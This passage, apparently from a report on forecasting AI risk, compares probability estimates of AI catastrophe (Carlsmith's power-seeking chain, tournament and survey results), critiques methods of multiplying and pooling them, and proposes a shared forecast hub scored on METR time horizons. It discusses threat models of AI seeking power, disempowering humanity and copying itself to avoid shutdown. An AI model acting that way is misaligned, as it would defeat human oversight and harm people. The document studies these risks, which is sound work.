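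| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed AI seeks power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
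| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six steps | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every step, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The result ranged from about 1% to 40% with low and high values for the steps.

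The right-hand column shows the median estimates of superforecasters who reviewed the argument for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Carlsmith published them in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Their medians give the first three steps a combined probability of 42%, twice his 21%, but give the last three 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought it more likely than he did that safe AI would be much harder to build, but they were far more confident that people would contain the damage. Their estimates didn't change his view much. He considers the sixth step largely a question of ethics.

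In the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the probability of the final outcome directly. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the participants' median estimates for two outcomes and the results of a follow-up survey that asked about extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds figures from its later project, which included both worried and skeptical participants.

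A survey can collect probabilities for both the steps and the outcome. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps to cover catastrophe at any date, given that someone invents AGI.

Some newer models break harm into separate threats. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one:

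expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of the four factors by half, expected damage would be about five times as high. The researchers first estimated the factors without AI, using records of past attacks and expert review. They then estimated how the factors would change as AI improved on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts estimated these changes for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds separated by a discussion, and language models standing in for experts produced estimates on a larger scale. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language models' estimates were often lower than the humans'. The researchers simulated each expert's estimates separately and mixed the results in a linear pool.

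In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time already increased the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, but their results are in dollars per year, so researchers could compare some of them with actual losses.

| Source | What AI has to cause | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, by one route | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
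| Tournament, in Hadshar | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| Tournament, in Hadshar | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Follow-up survey, in Hadshar | Human extinction | By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | Superforecasters 1%, AI experts 6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | Skeptics 0.12%, concerned group 20% |
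| Bates | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI | Any date, once AGI exists | 23% |
| Murray and colleagues | Economic damage from cyberattacks | Each year | An amount of money |

Estimates depend almost as much on how the outcome is defined and what is assumed as on who is answering. In the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction was less than a fifth of their estimate for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was a quarter of theirs. Among superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the median estimate for extinction from 0.225% to 1%.

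Even careful comparisons can mix different outcomes. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 14% chance of reaching the fourth step beside the tournament's figures for catastrophe. But that step requires $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity dying.

### Long chains and missing routes

Critics of Carlsmith's method argue that multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely. In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky cites the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump passed the first four, those numbers implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

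Yudkowsky identifies three causes of the error. People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so each added stage lowers the product.

The first mistake can have a large effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world handles AI badly in every respect, in which case each of six steps toward disaster is 95% likely, and that otherwise each step is 50% likely. The chance of all six is then 0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.5⁶, or 16%. A forecaster who uses the initial average probability of 59% for every step gets only 4%. The correct probability for the sixth step, given the first five, is 89%, because a world that has gone through those five is probably one that handles AI badly.

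In two surveys, direct estimates for a whole scenario were higher than the product of the estimates for its steps. When the superforecasters estimated the probability of Carlsmith's whole scenario directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. In Bates' survey, the average direct estimate was 23.2%, while the product of the average answers for the steps was 18.7%. Nobody knows whether the direct estimates or the products are more accurate. A product of medians can also differ from the direct median for purely arithmetical reasons.

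Some people defend multiplying a chain of probabilities. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had used as a particularly bad example, replied that his probabilities were already conditional and asked for more evidence before anyone called the method a fallacy. Carlsmith points out that some events require many steps, which a single direct estimate can hide. He also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't bias his estimate, because he already had the longer version in mind.

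He accepts that his estimate is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because disaster could come without all six steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) allows for two routes:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned, and p₄ that an aligned AI can't be corrected. If each is 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead separates permanent outcomes that follow a catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual loss of human control.

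Listing many routes to disaster can also push an estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance of disaster. If the forecaster chose 5% only because smaller numbers felt overconfident, most of that 40% comes from the length of the list.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) instead puts the chance of ruin above 90% because he thinks survival requires many things to go right. The estimate depends heavily on which outcome is assumed to need several steps. If six steps are needed and each is 80% likely, the probability of disaster is 26% when the steps lead to disaster and 74% when they lead to survival.

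Soares acknowledges that his steps are correlated, since a world competent enough to solve one problem will probably solve others. The chance of survival therefore can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists. The critic titotal objected in a comment that Soares doesn't list his assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) shows how much an estimate of catastrophe can depend on how a modeler divides up the possibilities. Grossi examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which any of four layers can protect humanity: AI progress stalls, people ban dangerous research, the AI is aligned, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 6.25%.

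But some ways of overseeing AI rely on aligned AI, so they fail when alignment does. If half of them rely on it, the last layer fails 75% of the time and the chance of disaster rises to 9.4%. Adding a fifth layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of, again at 50%, would cut the original figure to 3.1%, or to 0.4% if that layer contained four separate stories. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for choosing a number for the unknown layer.

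In the institute's collaboration, the two sides also disagreed about what normally happens. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did when humans reached new continents. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave them more weight. Both sides expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

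These disputes are about structure, but the available models hardly represent them. In *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*, Bates, writing as Froolow (2022), found only one model, Carlsmith's, with a number for every step from the invention of AI to catastrophe. A fuller search found ten reviews that put new numbers into the same steps. With Carlsmith's own, that makes eleven sets of estimates with one structure, like eleven runs of a single climate model. Skeptical models are especially scarce. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), hardly any scholarly work sets out the skeptics' case systematically.

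### Pooling four estimates

Suppose four forecasters estimate the probability of the same event by the same date as 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The mean of their estimates is 15.9% and the median is 6.5%. The geometric mean of odds, which Epoch AI used to combine judgments about timelines, gives 5.7%.

The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Rule | Original estimates | Lowest is 0.0004% | Highest is 99% |
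|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.9% | 15.8% | 28.1% |
| Median | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7% | 1.1% | 16.1% |

For a yes-or-no event, the mean of the forecasts is the linear pool, so it suits forecasters who disagree about how the world works. But it depends mostly on the highest forecast. The 50% forecast makes up nearly four-fifths of the sum of the forecasts.

The median limits the influence of extreme estimates, high or low, which is why the COVID-19 hub adopted it for numerical forecasts. Using it means assuming that an extreme estimate is more likely to be a mistake than to reflect information the others lack. In this example, the person at 50% could raise their estimate to 99% without changing the median.

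The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who have much the same information and differ because each weighs it imperfectly. It also handles new evidence consistently. If all four learn something that triples their odds, the pooled figure becomes 15.5% whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 27% and pooling first gives 36%. A commenter on Bates' essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, called the geometric mean of odds a good default for equally well-informed forecasters, but noted exceptions and objections from the philosopher Toby Ord. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled result zero, so Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. As a result, an answer of 99.9% was entered as a higher probability than an answer of 100%.

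Bates' headline estimate of 1.6% depends heavily on the averaging rule. Bates simulates many possible worlds by drawing a value for each step from the range of survey answers and multiplying these values to get the world's risk. One low value is enough to make a world safe, so more than half of the simulated worlds have a risk below 3%. The geometric mean of odds across these worlds is 1.6%, while the ordinary mean is about 9.7%. If the simulated worlds represent real possibilities, the ordinary mean is the overall chance of catastrophe. Bates argues that the distribution matters more than either figure, because finding out whether we live in a safe world or a dangerous one would be more useful than refining the average.

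Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability further from a starting point. The case for it is that forecasters with separate evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. If three doctors each have a different test result that points to the same disease, the patient is more likely to have it than any one doctor believes. For odds:

pooled odds = s × (g/s)ᵃ

Here g is the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, s is the odds they would all have given before seeing any evidence, and a measures how separate their evidence is. For four forecasters, a is 1 if they all have the same evidence and 4 if their evidence is completely separate.

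| How separate the evidence is | Starting point of 50% | Starting point of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Identical (a = 1) | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Somewhat separate (a = 1.5) | 1.5% | 13% |
| Completely separate (a = 4) | 0.001% | 93% |

Extremizing treats the same four forecasts as evidence that catastrophe is unlikely if the starting point is 50%, but likely if it is 1%. Forecasters disagree about the right starting point for AI, and most have read the same arguments, so there is little reason to extremize. The mean seems the best of the other rules when forecasters hold rival views of how AI will develop, as the skeptics and the concerned group do. The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when several people estimate probabilities for the same six steps.

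Weighting some forecasters more than others would require a substitute for a record of accuracy on long-range risks. Participants' short-range accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to their views on those risks. For questions beyond 2030, the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best were less worried about the risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, though the top fifth was only five people. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. Weighting forecasts by these scores would mainly reward people for knowing what others think.

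### What quiet years can settle

Time does provide some evidence. Suppose one model gives a 1% chance of catastrophe every year and another gives 10%. A year without one had a 99% chance under the first model and a 90% chance under the second, so it favors the first by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. To reach odds of 20 to 1:

years needed = ln(20) / ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 31

If the second model were right, the chance of catastrophe within those 31 years would be 96%. With yearly risks of 0.1% and 1%, the wait would be about 331 years.

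Real forecasts are even harder to tell apart this way. Suppose someone weights the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts equally, then updates the weights at each date if AI has not killed a tenth of humanity by then.

| No catastrophe by | Superforecasters' probability of catastrophe | AI experts' probability of catastrophe | Evidence for the superforecasters | Their new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
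| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 1.003 to 1 | 50.1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1.04 to 1 | 51.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.11 to 1 | 52.7% |

If the period until 2100 is quiet, we would learn about as much from it as from a single quiet year in the first example. We learn even less from the years before anyone builds AI capable of causing a catastrophe, because both sides expect those years to be quiet.

### Can earlier events tell the models apart?

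Incidents, failed safeguards and evaluation results could provide evidence sooner. Suppose a high-risk model gives a 60% chance of a serious incident by 2030 and a low-risk model gives 10%. An incident by then would favor the high-risk model by 6 to 1, while no incident would favor the low-risk model by 2.25 to 1, as much as eight or nine quiet years in the first example.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk. The researchers rated how informative some of the questions were, with 100% meaning as informative as learning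 whether the extinction happens.

The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3%. A question about AI systems taking away people's rights or property by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, scored 3.6%. None of the ten popular questions from forecasting platforms scored above 0.3%. The questions about 2030 from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The scores are rough because McCaslin and colleagues had only a few forecasters, who made many of their estimates very quickly. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now collects public forecasts of extinction conditional on four of the questions.

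The two sides tend to look for different evidence. In the institute's collaboration, skeptics gave more weight to lethal technologies and demonstrated power-seeking, while the concerned group gave more weight to progress on alignment. One of the questions that mattered most to both groups was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

Even a dramatic precursor can do little to distinguish two models. The chance of reaching $1 trillion of damage is 14% in Carlsmith's chain and 10% with the superforecasters' medians, so such a disaster would favor his numbers by only 1.3 to 1. The estimates differ mainly on what would follow. If the remaining steps were unchanged, the chance of existential catastrophe after such a disaster would be 38% with Carlsmith's numbers and 2% with the superforecasters'. Distinguishing them would require evidence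 about containment, such as how often people regain control after smaller failures.

Using small failures as evidence about large ones requires assumptions about whether both have similar causes and how people respond to the small ones. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, so an early incident could make a later catastrophe less likely. Soares doubts this because governments responded so poorly to COVID-19. Grossi suggests that a warning could even backfire. After nuclear accidents, funding for new reactors dried up and countries kept using older, less safe designs. A failed attempt to ban AI research could similarly leave people with outdated ways of overseeing AI.

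Similarly, testing safeguards separately doesn't show how often they fail together. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, both fail in about 1 of 10,000 attempts when their failures are unrelated, but in about 1 of 100 when the same weakness causes every failure.

### One number or separate storylines

The best argument for publishing a single pooled probability is that people have to compare AI with other risks. Murray and colleagues want regulators to be able to set limits on expected harm, as they can for nuclear power. Readers can also see disagreements in numerical estimates that they would miss in phrases like "significant risk". But a pooled number is useful only if readers know which outcome and date it refers to and what rule was used to pool the estimates.

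A pooled number can also hide disagreements that matter for policy. Suppose one group gives an 8% chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control and 0.5% from people misusing AI, and another group gives the reverse. If the two can't happen together, both groups' totals are 8.5%, so pooling the totals shows no disagreement, even though the groups would spend a safety budget very differently.

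Separate storylines keep such differences visible. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) uses this approach, supposing that the transition to AGI has gone very badly and considering which scenarios could have led there. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. They point out that defense planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a policy would change that chance.

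The tournament provides some support for this view. Although the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters', both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several risks. The groups differed when they divided a hypothetical $50 billion from scratch at the end of the tournament, with the superforecasters giving more to nuclear risk. People may not need to agree on a probability to decide where small additions should go, though they probably do to divide a whole budget.

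If storylines carry no probabilities, a vivid but far-fetched one can get as much attention as a likely one. A better compromise is to publish a range of probabilities for each storyline, as the IPCC partly did by showing its low-confidence sea-level projections separately. A regulator who needs a total could then combine the ranges with stated weights, allowing for storylines that overlap.

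## Proposals for a shared AI forecast hub, and how one would work

A hub could score forecasts of what AI will be able to do in six months, but it could not usefully score forecasts of AI catastrophe. Several people have proposed ways to collect such short-term forecasts, test the models behind them or report where experts agree. Software from the epidemic hubs could do much of the routine work.

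### Validation, version control and consensus

Sarma and colleagues make the broadest proposal. They argue that influential AI timeline models should get the same kind of adversarial scrutiny as climate and macroeconomic models. They want outsiders to replicate models such as Cotra's biological anchors, build rivals with different structures, and look for conditions under which the leading forecasts fail. Their proposal also includes a public record of each model's assumptions. Several institutions would share this work, all independent of the companies whose progress they forecast.

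They also propose frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard wording and rules for settling each question. The results could help weight long-range forecasts, although they say how to do this is an open problem. The 2022 tournament offers little support for the idea, since forecasters' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-range risk.

*We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes something smaller. Each forecaster would keep one file with a probability distribution for an agreed milestone and explain every revision, much as programmers use Git to record each change to a file and the reason for it. It also objects that quarterly updates are too slow. Five days after the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which arguably made some of the new inputs out of date. A member of the project replied that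 the group could easily post small updates as its views changed, but was wary of committing to something that might become a chore, which suggests that a hub will lose forecasters if it asks too much of them.

Other proposals follow the IPCC's example. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give a similar role in AI policy to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, because the government summits held since 2023 often lack its standing among scientists. *The intergovernmental panel on global catastrophic risks* proposes a panel with a broader scope that would report where experts agree, where they disagree and what they don't know. One objection raised in the discussion of that proposal is that populist politicians can target such a body.

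A consensus report is also slow. According to Sarma and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates before the end of that year because AI was advancing too fast for an annual schedule. Such a report could explain why models disagree, but it couldn't replace regular forecasts.

One small registry, the AI Prophecy Index, already lists 56 public predictions about AI and calculates the share of resolved ones that came true. This hit rate isn't a proper score, because someone who predicts only near-certainties will look better than someone who gives honest odds on hard questions.

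### What the hubverse could provide

*Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes the free software that many epidemic hubs now share. Hub organizers began building it in 2022 so that each new hub wouldn't have to write its own, and FluSight has used it since the 2023–24 season.

A hub's organizers first write a task file, which defines what teams predict, how far ahead, in what form and when each round opens. Each team then submits one table per model per round. Every row contains one number, such as the 25% quantile of next week's flu admissions in Massachusetts, and the other columns identify the model, the task and the type of number. Software checks each table against the task file. Other programs combine the forecasts in a linear pool or a quantile average, with or without weights, and score them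 against the outcomes.

| Part of the hubverse | Use in epidemic hubs | Possible use in an AI hub |
|---|---|---|
| Task file | Flu admissions in 53 places, by week | METR's longest time horizon in 3, 6 and 12 months |
| Scenario column | Vaccination policies, new variants | Compute growth, regulation |
| Outcome data | Hospital records | METR's published estimates |
| Model description | Methods and data | Methods, inputs and conflicts of interest |
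| Cumulative probabilities | Chance that a rate is at or below each of several values | Chance that a milestone has arrived by each of several dates |

The last row suits milestones that may never arrive, because a list of cumulative probabilities can simply stop short of 100%.

Hubverse hubs currently have to use a version-controlled site such as GitHub, which records when each file arrived and what changed. An AI hub built on this software would therefore have most of the features in the Git proposal. Kerr and colleagues also mention that a hub can collect estimates of parameters, such as a disease's incubation period. If an AI hub collected each team's doubling time and expected growth in compute, it would start the shared record of assumptions that Sarma and colleagues want. Setting up a hub still takes technical skill, and most of the tools require the programming language R, but finding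 good outcome data and enough models is harder.

### A first round

Suppose a hub opens its first round in January 2027 and asks for forecasts of the longest 50% time horizon of any publicly released AI model, as measured by METR. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to each model's results on tasks of different lengths (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

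If the starting horizon is 40 hours, a simple trend-line baseline has this median after t months:

median horizon = 40 × 2^(t/3.6)

A baseline also needs a spread. The next table assumes a standard deviation of half a doubling after three months, which grows with the square root of time and reaches one doubling after a year. A real hub would base the spread on how far past horizons differed from the trend.

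| Months ahead | Median | 50% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71 hours | 56 to 90 | 40 to 126 |
| 6 | 127 hours | 91 to 177 | 57 to 284 |
| 12 | 403 hours | 253 to 643 | 129 to 1,261 |

Teams would submit quantiles for the same dates. The hub would calculate the weighted interval score on the logarithm of the horizon, as CDC did with flu admissions in 2023–24, so that the 12-month forecasts wouldn't dominate the average.

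The baseline would be hard to beat, but it could be badly wrong. *METR Time Horizons* compares a doubling time of 3.5 months with METR's original estimate of seven months, and with a return to seven months by the end of 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach only 131 hours after a year, barely inside the baseline's 90% interval.

Cotra made a real forecast of this kind in January 2026, giving 15, 24 and 40 hours as the 20%, 50% and 80% quantiles of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. By early March she considered this much too conservative. A work week is close to her 80% quantile, though METR has changed its tasks since the forecast.

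The hub would have to specify the measurement method as well as the source. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modeling mistake lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to more than a month of progress at the current pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady trend in hours may therefore not reflect steady growth in ability. A sensible rule would count models released by the target date and use METR's standard estimates as they stand 60 days later.

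### When the benchmark saturates

METR may be unable to measure a horizon of 400 hours. It warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous tasks, and although the November update added much longer tasks, these are expensive to test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two experts complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. With 400-hour tasks, the same design would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work.

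A test can saturate within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on tasks that an AI must do without writing out its reasoning. The test developers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026, close to the most the tasks could measure.

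A hub could handle saturation by announcing a ceiling in advance, for example 200 hours. If METR's tasks show only that the horizon is above 200 hours, the hub would treat the outcome as exactly 200 and lower any higher forecast quantile to 200 before scoring. Honest forecasts would still have the best expected score, although the hub couldn't distinguish a forecast of 300 hours from one of 3,000. The hub shouldn't cancel the question, because saturation is most likely when AI improves quickly. Canceling would remove the outcomes for which high forecasts score well, giving forecasters a reason to forecast too low.

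The hub would also need a fallback measure in case METR stopped publishing estimates. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a reasonable choice because it combines many benchmarks. *METR Time Horizons* also notes that the index's growth rate roughly doubled in early 2024, as did the growth rate of METR's horizons. Teams should forecast both measures from the start, since nobody can reliably convert one into the other after the outcome is known.

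Both measures may overstate general progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. In one of METR's new tasks that require judgement, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The hub could have teams forecast the share of useful designs as a second target. A trend line would stay at zero, so any team that correctly predicted the first success would beat it.

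### Four conditional forecasts

Sarma and colleagues want forecasts that show decision-makers how timelines would change under different policies. A hub could request forecasts for each combination of assumptions about computing power growth and regulation, as the epidemic hubs did for vaccination and new variants.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a simple model for the first axis. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves only as fast as compute for experiments allows. If both kinds of compute grow together, then:

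future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so if compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year, halving its growth would reduce that to √4.5, or about 2.1-fold, a year. This would double the doubling time of the horizon from 3.6 to 7.2 months.

For regulation, suppose the question is whether the United States requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The table shows the baseline's median horizon after a year, assuming that approval delays each release by three months and has no other effect.

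| | No approval requirement | Approval required |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows more than threefold (4.5-fold in the baseline) | Scenario A: 403 hours | Scenario B: 226 hours |
| Compute grows threefold or less (2.1-fold in the baseline) | Scenario C: 127 hours | Scenario D: 95 hours |

The threefold boundary ensures that exactly one scenario comes true, so the hub can score every team's forecast for that one. It can also check each team's consistency immediately. Suppose a team gives the four scenarios probabilities of 60%, 10%, 25% and 5%, and puts the chance of a horizon above 300 hours at 70%, 30%, 10% and 5% respectively. Together, these imply an overall chance of 48%. If the team's overall forecast is 70%, at least one of its probabilities needs to change.

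Teams with different models should disagree most about the bottom row. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute, which matters greatly in the AI Futures Model. Their evidence is limited to two families of AI models, in which the horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute. Their main example also shows how quickly such forecasts become outdated. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they found that a slowdown would delay AI with a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. But if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it will reach a month of work in mid-2027.

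These conditional forecasts don't measure a law's effect. A government might require approval because AI had just advanced unusually fast, so the longest horizons could occur in years with strict rules. To estimate that effect, the hub would have to specify that the rule starts regardless of recent progress, which would make the forecast a scenario projection that the hub couldn't score directly. An approval rule could also lower the published horizon by keeping new models out of public use, without slowing research inside companies.

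The scenarios help with the objection that forecasts change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the industry. If a team's forecast of rapid AI progress led a government to require approval, the overall forecast might fail because people had acted on it. The hub could still fairly score the team's forecast for the scenario with that rule. Similarly, if a forecast attracted investment, the effect would show up as faster compute growth. But the hub would miss effects outside the scenarios' two axes, such as talented people moving into AI research.

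### Scoring a date before it arrives

Many readers would care more about when a milestone will arrive than about next year's time horizon. A hub can start scoring these forecasts before the milestone arrives, because each year without it counts against forecasters who expected it early. If F(t) is the probability that a forecaster gave to arrival by date t, the logarithmic score is:

not yet arrived by date t: ln[1 − F(t)]

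arrived between dates s and t: ln[F(t) − F(s)]

Suppose forecaster A gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving in the coming year and forecaster B gives it 10%.

| | A's score | B's score | What the year shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival | ln 0.7 = −0.36 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 | 1.3 to 1 in favor of B |
| Arrival | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | 3 to 1 in favor of A |

If both repeat the same probabilities every year, it takes 12 years without the milestone to favor B by 20 to 1. Even if B is right, the chance of going that long without the milestone is only 28%. The evidence favors A most if the milestone arrives in the first year, and then only by 3 to 1. Each year without the milestone reduces A's advantage, and an arrival in the sixth year or later would favor B.

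Quarterly rounds don't solve this problem. If the forecasters just divide their yearly probabilities into quarters, their scores for four quiet quarters add up to the score for one quiet year. More milestones would help. If A gave 30% and B gave 10% for each of many unrelated milestones, reaching 20-to-1 odds in favor of the right forecaster would take about 20 one-year forecasts on average if A was right, and about 26 if B was. With five such milestones a year, that would take four or five years. Most AI milestones are related, so in practice it would take longer.

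The same method works on published forecasts. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave Automated Coder (AC) a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027. Linear interpolation between Eli Lifland's published quantiles gives about 16% for the same date. The evidence will favor Kokotajlo by about 3 to 1 if AC has arrived by then, and Lifland by 1.7 to 1 if it hasn't.

AC itself would be difficult for a hub to use, because its definition depends on what a company would give up, which outsiders can't observe. The first METR horizon above 167 hours, about a month of work, would be much easier to check. The trend-line baseline gives this a 29% chance within six months and 90% within a year. But the answer to this question comes from the same data as the quantile forecasts, so it would add little new evidence. Forecasters who did well on it might still be poor at predicting AC, which requires judging how far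 benchmark results carry over to real work.

### Private data and interested forecasters

AI companies hold some of the best evidence about AI progress. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR kept the right to say when its findings depended significantly on redacted information, but readers still can't examine that information.

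Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies record measures such as the share of code or experiments produced by AI in a standard format, so that they could later share the totals with regulators or trusted evaluators. A hub could use one of these totals as a target if an independent evaluator agreed to publish it every quarter. Until then, it would have to rely mainly on public outcomes. Company employees could use unreleased results to forecast those outcomes. This would make the hub's forecasts more accurate, but the employees' scores wouldn't show that they had better models or judgement than other forecasters.

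Companies can influence outcomes too, for instance by releasing a model just before or after a deadline. Benchmark owners may also have interests in the results. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that contributing mathematicians learned this only later.

A proper score does little to discourage dishonest forecasts when a forecaster gains more from moving the published forecast than from being accurate. In a linear pool of ten equally weighted forecasters, one person who reports 90% instead of an honest 20% raises the result by seven percentage points. The hub could require forecasters to declare their employers and investments, then publish its pooled forecast with and without those who have a stake in it. It can't exclude them altogether, because they include many of the people who know most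 about AI.

### Too few teams, and too much trust in the result

Kerr and colleagues cite research suggesting that an ensemble needs at least four models to beat a baseline reliably. Finding four independent AI timeline models would be difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher's timeline model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so the two together should probably get the weight of one model. Funders could pay outside groups to build models with different structures, as Sarma and colleagues recommend.

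The hub could include human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel about METR's time horizons, although its April 2026 questions concerned the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one. The hub could also run published models itself. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that converts any path of compute growth into a path for the time horizon, and the hubverse developers plan to let hubs run standard models on shared data. Running models centrally would reduce the work for forecasters, which the AI Futures Project member was concerned more frequent updates would increase.

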